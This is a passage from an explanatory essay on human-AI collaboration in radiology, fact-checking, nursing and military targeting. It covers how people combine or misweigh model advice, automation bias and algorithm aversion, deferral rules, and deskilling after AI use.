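One hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI. This fits the data. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews will usually be wrong when she overrules a model that is right 73% of the time. If the pattern holds as models improve, a person and a model together will do worse than the model alone in more and more tasks.

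The averages don't reliably predict results in any particular reading room, because nearly 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Many participants were students or online workers, and researchers chose tasks that suited a laboratory. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided a task between people and AI according to a plan fixed in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it remains unclear whether dividing tasks this way works.

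*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure what a person adds to a model. It compares how well an ideal decision-maker would do with only the model's predictions and how well she would do if she also had the person's answers. If there is no difference, no way of combining the two can beat the model.

Guo and colleagues used the same approach to find out which clues people and a model use. Their data came from an experiment in which participants judged whether videos were genuine, before and after seeing the predictions of a model that was 65% accurate. The model made good use of flickering faces, which are a sign of manipulation, while participants made little use of them. Even after seeing the model's predictions, participants still missed much of the information this clue offered.

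### Radiologists and a better model

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, a task close to their daily work. Along with the X-ray, the radiologists saw a model's probabilities for several abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. The model had learned from X-rays alone. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if the average probability given by five chest specialists was above 50%. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with specialists, the same kind of ground truth that troubled the managers at Urbanside, though the main results held under several other definitions.

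The radiologists and the model seemed well placed to do better together than either alone. The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85, and an ideal combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' estimates would have reached 0.88. The radiologists also had the clinical history, which the model lacked and which reduced their average error by 4%.

The model's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the model's. They became more accurate when the model gave a very low probability of an abnormality but less accurate when its probability was in the uncertain middle range, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Extra information cannot, on average, make someone who uses it correctly less accurate, so the radiologists must have been using it incorrectly.

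To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the estimates that radiologists gave for the same patient with and without AI:

log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without AI).

The odds are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1, and would count as evidence from the AI only what it added to what she already knew. In the best-fitting version, radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight (b = 0.26) than their own (d = 0.88). They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

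Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist do worse with AI than without it, because it can move her judgment in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain this harm. A radiologist who makes only that mistake still adjusts her judgment in the right direction, though not far enough, and does better than she would without AI.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks this patient has a 20% chance of having it, or odds of 1:4. The model gives 40%. For someone who knew only the base rate, that score would multiply the odds by six. If the radiologist multiplied her own odds by six, she would get 6:4, or 60%. But the model's score probably reflects the same shadow, so it adds very little information. It may even be a reason to lower her estimate, if the model usually gives real cases with such a shadow more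 than 40%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would end up at about 32%. She avoids most of the error because she gives the AI little weight, but her estimate still rises without a good reason.

The radiologists' answers show this pattern. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' own estimates were higher on average with AI than without it. Using the evidence correctly would have lowered their estimates.

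### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

If people combine evidence badly, it may be better not to have them combine it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if the model's score determined whether a case went to the model alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who could see the score. After accounting for the cost of radiologists' time, the best policy sent most cases to either the model or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the score. When the model is nearly certain, a radiologist's review takes time and may replace a right answer with a wrong one, while an uncertain model's score tends to mislead the radiologist.

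This conclusion depends on how radiologists use AI now. If they combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would assign many more cases to radiologists working with AI. Even in the experiment, 48% of them did better on average with AI than without it. The experiment also gave radiologists only probabilities, without marks on the image. A mark shows a radiologist where to look again and lets her check the model's finding, so joint work may succeed more often with marks.

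In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) directly tested several ways for people and AI to work together. Their online participants, who were not professional fact-checkers, judged whether statements were true or false. The AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
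| People decide and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | about 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

When people made every decision with the AI's help, they did slightly worse than the AI alone, as one would expect from the meta-analysis. Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than leaving them all to either one, even when people never saw the AI's judgments. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, so nearly all of the benefit came from deciding who should judge which statement.

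The benefit may not last as models improve. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still leave some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

In medicine, the best way to divide work between a specialist and AI may depend on the patient's risk. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) describes work by Dai and Singh, who concluded that AI should examine low-risk patients first, to avoid needless treatment, and give a second opinion after the specialist for high-risk patients, to avoid missed diagnoses. For patients at intermediate risk, where uncertainty is greatest, they found that it was sometimes best not to use AI.

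### When more information makes decisions worse

The radiologists' mistake is an example of correlation neglect, treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Amin and colleagues work out when this makes AI assistance harmful. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from many small clues. The AI has some of the same clues and others the person lacks. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

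Amin and colleagues measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, so evidence with less random error has a higher precision. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's, and let T be the sum of all three. The average squared error is 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI but neglects the overlap, it is

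1 ÷ T + 2λτ_A ÷ T².

The first term is the error she would make if the two sets of clues were separate. The second is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when λ is zero.

The table gives the results of these formulas for an overlap of 60%, with τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1. The last column shows the error of someone who correctly accounts for the overlap.

| Strength of AI's evidence (τ_A) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
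| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A person who neglects the overlap does slightly worse with the weak AI, because double-counting hurts her more than the new information helps. With an AI as good as she is, she does better than either would alone. The strongest AI in the table also improves her performance, but that AI would do better without her. A person who allowed for the overlap would do better than the AI alone in every row, though only slightly in the last.

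If the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps a person who neglects the overlap. Above 50%, the AI has to reach a certain strength before it helps. Above 75% (with these values of τ₀ and τ_H), working together is never the best option, and whichever party is better alone should make the decision.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves. This conclusion follows only if people never learn to allow for the overlap, as their model assumes. They also assume that people correctly judge how reliable each source is, but the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. No experiment has yet tested their thresholds, and they leave measuring the overlap in real work to future research.

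They advise training models to predict what people miss rather than what people already know. For mammography, this would mean giving special weight to interval cancers. In targeting, it would mean favouring evidence the analyst hasn't read.

### Learning to defer

A system can also learn how to divide the cases. In learning to defer, engineers train a model together with a rule that passes a case to a person when the person's expected error is lower. The training data must include people's answers as well as the correct ones. If r is 1 for a case that goes to the person and 0 for a case that the model keeps, training tries to minimise the sum over all cases of

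(1 − r) × model's error + r × person's error.

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the engineers give it more weight. Training the model together with the rule that assigns cases means the model needn't be good at everything. If radiologists read scans of women with breast implants better than the model does, the rule can send those scans to radiologists, and the model can specialise in the rest. The model may then be especially bad at reading scans with implants, which is a problem if no radiologist is available.

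As Amin and colleagues describe these methods, the model hands a case to the person without sharing any of its own information, so the person has no evidence to count twice. But the rule for handing over cases relies on the person's error rate in the training data, and that rate can change.

Suppose radiologists made errors on 10% of a group of difficult scans in the training data, and the model on 15%. The rule sends the next 1,000 such scans to radiologists, who make 100 errors where the model would have made 150. Then two radiologists leave, the rest have to read faster, and their error rate rises to 20%. They now make 200 errors per 1,000 scans, 50 more than the model would, but the rule still sends them the scans.

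A change in case mix can have the same effect even if the radiologists don't change. Suppose the 10% error rate was an average over two kinds of scan that the rule doesn't distinguish, with a rate of 5% for easier scans and 25% for harder ones. The average is 10% when three-quarters of the scans are easier, but it rises to 20% if the programme expands to a population where three-quarters are harder. The rule itself can also change the mix. A radiologist who used to see difficult scans scattered among easy ones may now see only difficult ones all day, and her old error rate may no longer apply.

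These figures are illustrations, but the fact-checking experiment suggests that human accuracy isn't fixed. Agarwal and colleagues used people's unaided answers to predict that they would correctly judge 61% of the statements the AI rated likely false and 74% of those it rated likely true. When participants saw the AI's rating, they got 73% and 78% right. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% chance. A rule based on unaided work would therefore have given a wrong estimate of how useful the same people were with AI, although the experiment did not vary their workload.

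Someone has to keep measuring both error rates to keep a deferral rule correct. A screening programme can measure them only slowly. An army may have almost no confirmed answers from which to learn the rule, and its analysts' workload can multiply on the first day of a war.

### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

A person and a model achieve complementarity on a set of cases if their error together is lower, by any margin, than that of the better one alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that this is badly suited to be the standard for such pairs, although many designers treat it as one. If a person is right 55% of the time, a model 56% and the two together 58%, they achieve complementarity but are still wrong in 42% of cases. The standard also doesn't account for the time and effort the gain required,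 and an overall gain can hide a loss for one group of patients.

Complementarity cannot guide a decision in progress, because people can establish it only once the correct answers are known. It may also disappear when the developer updates the model or the staff change their habits.

Ferrario and colleagues propose using complementarity as evidence of reliability. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Suppose a woman wants to know whether she can rely on a normal mammogram result. She has one reason to do so if the same person and model, working in the same way on the same task, have repeatedly done better together than either alone. Other reasons would include stable performance after updates, competent staff and a valid definition of the task. On this view, the pair can still deserve her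 confidence if it only equals an excellent model. A pair that is slightly more accurate may still be a bad design if the gain requires exhausting supervision.

This seems a better use of the concept, because the woman being screened needs the process to be rarely wrong, and it could be wrong often even if it does better than a person or a model alone. But establishing a record of success still requires knowing the correct answers to past cases, which a targeting cell will rarely have outside exercises.

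## Why people accept wrong predictions and reject right ones

A person who works with a model can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman for more tests because the software circled a harmless spot. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the radiologist overlooks a visible tumour that the software didn't circle. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better.

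A single wrong decision doesn't prove that someone was biased. If a radiologist can't tell whether a faint shadow is cancer, she should usually follow a model that is right about such shadows 95% of the time, and she will still be wrong in one case out of 20. An officer who rejects a correct target nomination may have had good reasons to doubt it. To establish a bias, researchers need to know how often the advice was right and what the person would have decided without it.

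Changing an assessment after seeing AI output doesn't prove bias, because the AI may have drawn attention to something the person missed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. When only their confidence changed, they mostly cited trust in the AI, so they may have become surer without looking at the mammogram again.

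### When checking seems worth the time

Suppose a reviewer can check a case before accepting the machine's answer. Let e be the probability that the machine is wrong, d the probability that a check would reveal the error, H the harm this would prevent, and c the cost of the check, which is mostly time she could spend on other cases. Checking is worthwhile when

e × d × H > c.

Suppose 5% of target nominations are wrong, and ten more minutes with a file would reveal half of those errors. A reviewer who spends the extra time on every file finds about one wrong nomination per 40 files, which takes her less than seven hours. If she believes that only 0.5% are wrong, she expects to need nearly 67 hours to find one, and she may decide to spend her time elsewhere. Her reasoning would be sound, but her estimate of the error rate would be ten times too low.

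Most of the known causes of automation bias affect one of these quantities. A heavy workload raises c, because more cases are waiting. When errors are rare, e is low and the reviewer gets little practice at spotting them. In the German screening study, cancers were rare among the scans the software had tagged as normal, and it is hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare.

A record of high accuracy also makes people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine can still let fewer errors through. If it makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and people accept half, 5 get through, compared with 20 if a worse machine makes 100 errors in the same number of cases and people accept a fifth. But a record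 can be misleading, because a targeting reviewer who never hears about wrongful strikes will think the system has hardly ever been wrong.

Blame changes how much of the harm H the reviewer expects to answer for. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the result is the same. In screening, passing a scan that the software didn't mark is a kind of inaction, so this tendency would encourage errors of omission. In targeting, the inaction is refusing to strike, so the same tendency would encourage officers to reject nominations. A commander who demands more strikes could reverse this by blaming officers for refusing. The Australian Army Research Centre also describes a pessimistic view that soldiers will take less care to keep things from going wrong if they can blame their technology.

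The timing of advice also matters. Someone who sees the machine's answer before examining the image may look for evidence that supports it and search the rest of the image less carefully.

Algorithm aversion has other causes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates aversion based on beliefs, where people think the algorithm is less able, from aversion based on preferences, where they dislike choosing an algorithm however able it is. Evidence that an algorithm is accurate can correct a mistaken belief but may not change a preference.

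### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that was presented as an AI system's but had been prepared for the experiment. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

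| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

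All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the right suggestions. If the percentages apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of those correctly and the very experienced radiologists about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions and overruled many of the right ones.

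These figures don't show how often automation bias occurs in a clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment measured responses to a simulated system rather than a real product. A system that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long in a screening programme. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the difference between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A rating one category too high or too low doesn't always change what happens to the woman.

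In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Of the scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged 63.3% unremarkable when working alone but only 23.3% with the AI. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on the most experienced readers.

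Experience doesn't always protect people from accepting wrong predictions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another review, describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In an experiment with pathologists, a model improved overall performance but misled people on hard cases.

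### Nurses and misleading predictions

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, describe how they tested nurses' responses to right and wrong AI predictions. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Depending on the experimental condition, participants had no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

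The researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases by comparing their levels of concern about each. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall can exceed 100% because participants can become more concerned about the other cases than about the emergencies. Suppose nurses without AI rate emergencies three points higher than other cases on average. A 60% improvement widens that gap to 4.8 points, a 100% fall closes it, and a 120% fall leaves emergencies rated 0.6 points lower than other cases.

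When nurses saw misleading predictions for cases they handled easily on their own, they got those cases wrong. The algorithm struggled with the same cases, so the nurses could in principle have made up for its weakness. Morey and his colleagues concluded that the nurses could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They found no sign that the nurses made less effort or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

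An average could easily hide this problem. Suppose 90% of predictions improve nurses' performance by 60% and the other 10% worsen it by 108% (the midpoints of the two ranges). Nurses would do about 43% better on average, and a hospital might be very pleased with the system, even though for one patient in ten the nurses would be slightly worse than useless at recognising an emergency.

AI Frontiers adds that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. This experiment is weak evidence for that claim because it included only 12 licensed nurses, and experience did help in the tests with radiologists. Experience probably helps most when experts can see for themselves that the advice is wrong.

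### The Vincennes and the Patriot

Armed forces have had fatal accidents both from accepting wrong predictions and from rejecting right ones. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

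According to the US Navy's investigation, the Aegis system recorded an aircraft climbing along a commercial air route and sending a civilian transponder signal. Crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military signal. They seem to have misread correct data because they expected an attack. People on the aircraft died, but the crew's apparent mistake was different from considering a machine's answer and deciding not to trust it.

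During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets that the system had misclassified as missiles. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

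These were errors of commission, but the crews may have trusted the software no more than their instructions required. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Army had trained operators to trust it. Kahn and colleagues argue that if official procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake lies with the organisation rather than the operator.

That trust was especially dangerous because missiles were so much rarer than friendly aircraft. According to the panel, there were roughly 4,000 coalition flights for every Iraqi ballistic missile. If a system recognised every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, about half of its missile alarms would be friendly aircraft. An operator can't be expected to work this out in a minute, so the people who write the procedures have to do it beforehand.

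### West Point cadets and enemy aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, for automation bias in a military setting. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Participants had to tell their own country's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

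For the main analysis, Kahn and colleagues used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted, as a share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

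The figures in the last row are about twice those in the first percentage row because only about half of the trials analysed had wrong advice. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as rejecting right advice if they did not switch to it, but acknowledge that these participants may simply have been confident in their first answers. They write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials doesn't fit that description well. The cadets made 1,180 identifications in the easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so they would have received advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all the trials with AI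 advice. The advice would have been right in about 258 of them.

If so, the 229 cases that count as algorithm aversion make up almost nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. The cadets answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, so in most of these cases they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The similar figures for the two groups would then be very weak evidence of how much either group distrusted AI.

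Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% of trials with human advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They showed no particular aversion to the algorithm. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told that it had not. For the public, this information made almost no difference (11.7% against 11.4%).

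Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but their study can't establish this. The cadets were also better at the task. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing lose no accuracy by following someone else's guess. The difference between the cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five rounds are a crude measure of skill. West Point may also attract people who are less easily swayed, and the two surveys were three years apart.

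The test didn't cover errors of omission, because participants who received no advice couldn't revise their answers and every round showed them an aircraft. An analyst with hours of video first has to notice that there is something to identify.

### Israeli soldiers and a copy of a targeting system

The experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real targeting. The researchers tested a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led people to consider the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

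Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. He writes that more detailed information "eliminated" this gap, a stronger claim than the abstract makes. He also reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

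The gap in approval rates between human and machine advice doesn't show which strikes the participants should have approved. Suppose they approved 90% of the strikes recommended by officers and 80% of those recommended by software, when only 60% of each were justified. They would trust the software less but still approve far too many of its recommendations, and their higher approval rate for officers could be the bigger problem.

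Some of what the researchers call aversion may also be reasonable. A soldier can ask an intelligence officer how he knows that a building is empty, and the officer can lose his job for inventing the answer. If the software gives no reasons, it makes sense to demand more from it before approving a strike that could kill a family. The effect of the explanations fits this interpretation, because people who merely disliked algorithms would have had less reason to change their minds. But making people more willing to approve strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes are justified.

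### Why people may behave differently at work

These results seem to conflict with reports that people approve targets as a matter of routine, such as the disputed claim that an Israeli officer spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender. Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming, often without evidence, that people will defer to AI in targeting. He is right that the assumption needs testing, but the experiments leave out several of the conditions most likely to make people defer.

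Repetition matters most. The cadets had ten test rounds, whereas a reviewer with 250 files a day would handle 7,500 in a month. The American artillery targeter in Manson's account distrusted the system at first and later found himself clicking "accept" over and over. Tests might have found algorithm aversion on his first day and automation bias some months later. The experiments and the reports from the field could therefore both be accurate.

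It is difficult to make wrong advice and cancer as rare in an experiment as they are in practice. The advice given to the cadets was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would knowingly accept. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the women whose mammograms radiologists read had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. The researchers chose this proportion to study how a high share of cancers affects radiologists. Most researchers, however, choose a high share because radiologists would otherwise have to read thousands of normal scans to produce a useful number of errors.

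The cadets had only seconds to identify each aircraft, so time pressure explains less than one might expect. But they had no queue of files waiting, no commander asking for more targets and no comrades under fire. They also knew that researchers were studying them, which tends to make people more careful. But the consequences were imaginary, which could have made them less careful, because a soldier may think harder about a strike that will really kill someone. Automation bias may therefore not always be worse in the field, but a short experiment can't rule out that it is. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for weeks and make wrong advice as rare as it is in real use.

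### What could help

A remedy should reduce how often people accept wrong advice without making them reject too much right advice. Suppose a system makes 950 right nominations and 50 wrong ones, and reviewers approve 40 of the wrong ones and reject 20 of the right ones. After a warning about automation bias, they approve only 20 wrong nominations but reject 96 right ones. The warning prevents 20 wrongful strikes and adds 76 missed targets, which is an improvement if a wrongful strike is more than 3.8 times as bad as a missed target. A study that counts only wrong approvals would make even a warning that led people to reject everything look good.

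Doctors can give up correct diagnoses after seeing wrong AI advice even when they decide first, as is often proposed. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, then saw fictitious AI advice and could revise their diagnoses. Right advice on everyday cases raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%. Wrong advice lowered it by 24 percentage points, but the doctors' confidence still rose by 5.7 points.

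The procedure still has two advantages. The person has to search the whole image before she knows where the software found something, which should reduce errors of omission. It also records her first opinion, so a clinic can send a colleague the cases in which she changed her mind. But she has to do the full work on every case, so the clinic saves little time. And an analyst can't form an independent opinion about video that the software never showed her.

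Explanations made the Israeli soldiers more willing to accept recommendations but did little to stop the nurses from following wrong predictions. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that nurses followed these predictions even when the annotations beside them didn't support them. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have led nurses to give the annotations more weight, but the researchers did not report testing one. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best got people to question the output and verify it independently.

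In an account by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment tested none of these, but participants in other experiments did see probabilities. The nurses saw a percentage rather than a plain warning, and it misled them badly when it was wrong. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also saw probabilities and became no more accurate on average. A probability helps only if it is low or uncertain in the cases the model gets wrong, because showing a 95% probability for a mistake makes the mistake more convincing.

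The evidence on training is encouraging but limited. The cadets took account of how well the adviser had been tested, as their education is supposed to teach them to do. The clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment followed their system even though they had been warned it was unreliable, so information about a system's reliability isn't always enough. A short course might even do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that automation bias follows a Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

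Training should probably include the software's mistakes. The radiologists in Dratsch's study began with ten correct suggestions and had no reason to expect wrong ones. A clinic or an army that introduces new software by demonstrating its successes puts its staff in much the same position. It could instead show them cases where the software gave a wrong answer with high confidence and have them work out why, much as readers who used the older British mammography software practised dismissing its false marks.

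Holding people accountable is risky if they can't check the software's output. A radiologist who is blamed for overruling the software, but not for following it, has a reason to follow it. If she is blamed for every mistake, she may recall far too many women for more tests. Holding her responsible makes more sense when she has the time and evidence to disagree with the software.

The Ohio State researchers think a machine should show people how its picture of the world may be wrong, even when the machine can't detect the problem. This is difficult, but designers could meet part of the requirement by displaying simple facts. A targeting display could show that its video of a warehouse is six hours old, and a mammography program could show that its training data included very few women with breast implants. A reviewer could then ask for new video or read the scan without the program's score.

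## What reliance does to skill and training

A radiologist can catch a model's mistakes because she has read thousands of mammograms. If the model takes over much of that reading, she gets less practice, and her checks may get worse. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. A clinic that keeps her mainly to catch the model's mistakes may therefore weaken the skill it depends on.

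A radiologist's loss of skill is easy to overlook because the combined results of person and model barely change. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 cancers, a radiologist working alone finds 80, their misses are unrelated, and a flag from either is enough for recall. She catches 8 of the 10 cancers the model misses, so together they find 98. If her skill declines until she would find only 60 alone, together they still find 96. But when the software fails, the clinic finds 60 of every 100 cancers instead of 80.

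A trainee who has had the model's help from the start may never acquire the skill, and nobody would see a decline because she has no earlier performance to compare with. She may also learn the model's mistakes. If it regularly classifies a certain kind of faint tumour as harmless, she may do the same without it. Practice alone could restore a faded skill, but correcting a wrong belief would also require someone to give her the right answers.

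### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen, but it was off on some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly three months before the introduction with unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years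 of experience.

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Nobody assigned patients to the periods at random, so other changes could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and more than a third of the records lacked a reason for the examination. But the later group also included more men, and this should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas.

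The centres were also much busier. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to test this. The centres with the highest rates before AI also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance.

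Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. If AI helps and only unaided work had suffered, the rate with AI should have been higher than the old unaided rate. Busier schedules, different patients or some other factor may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI.

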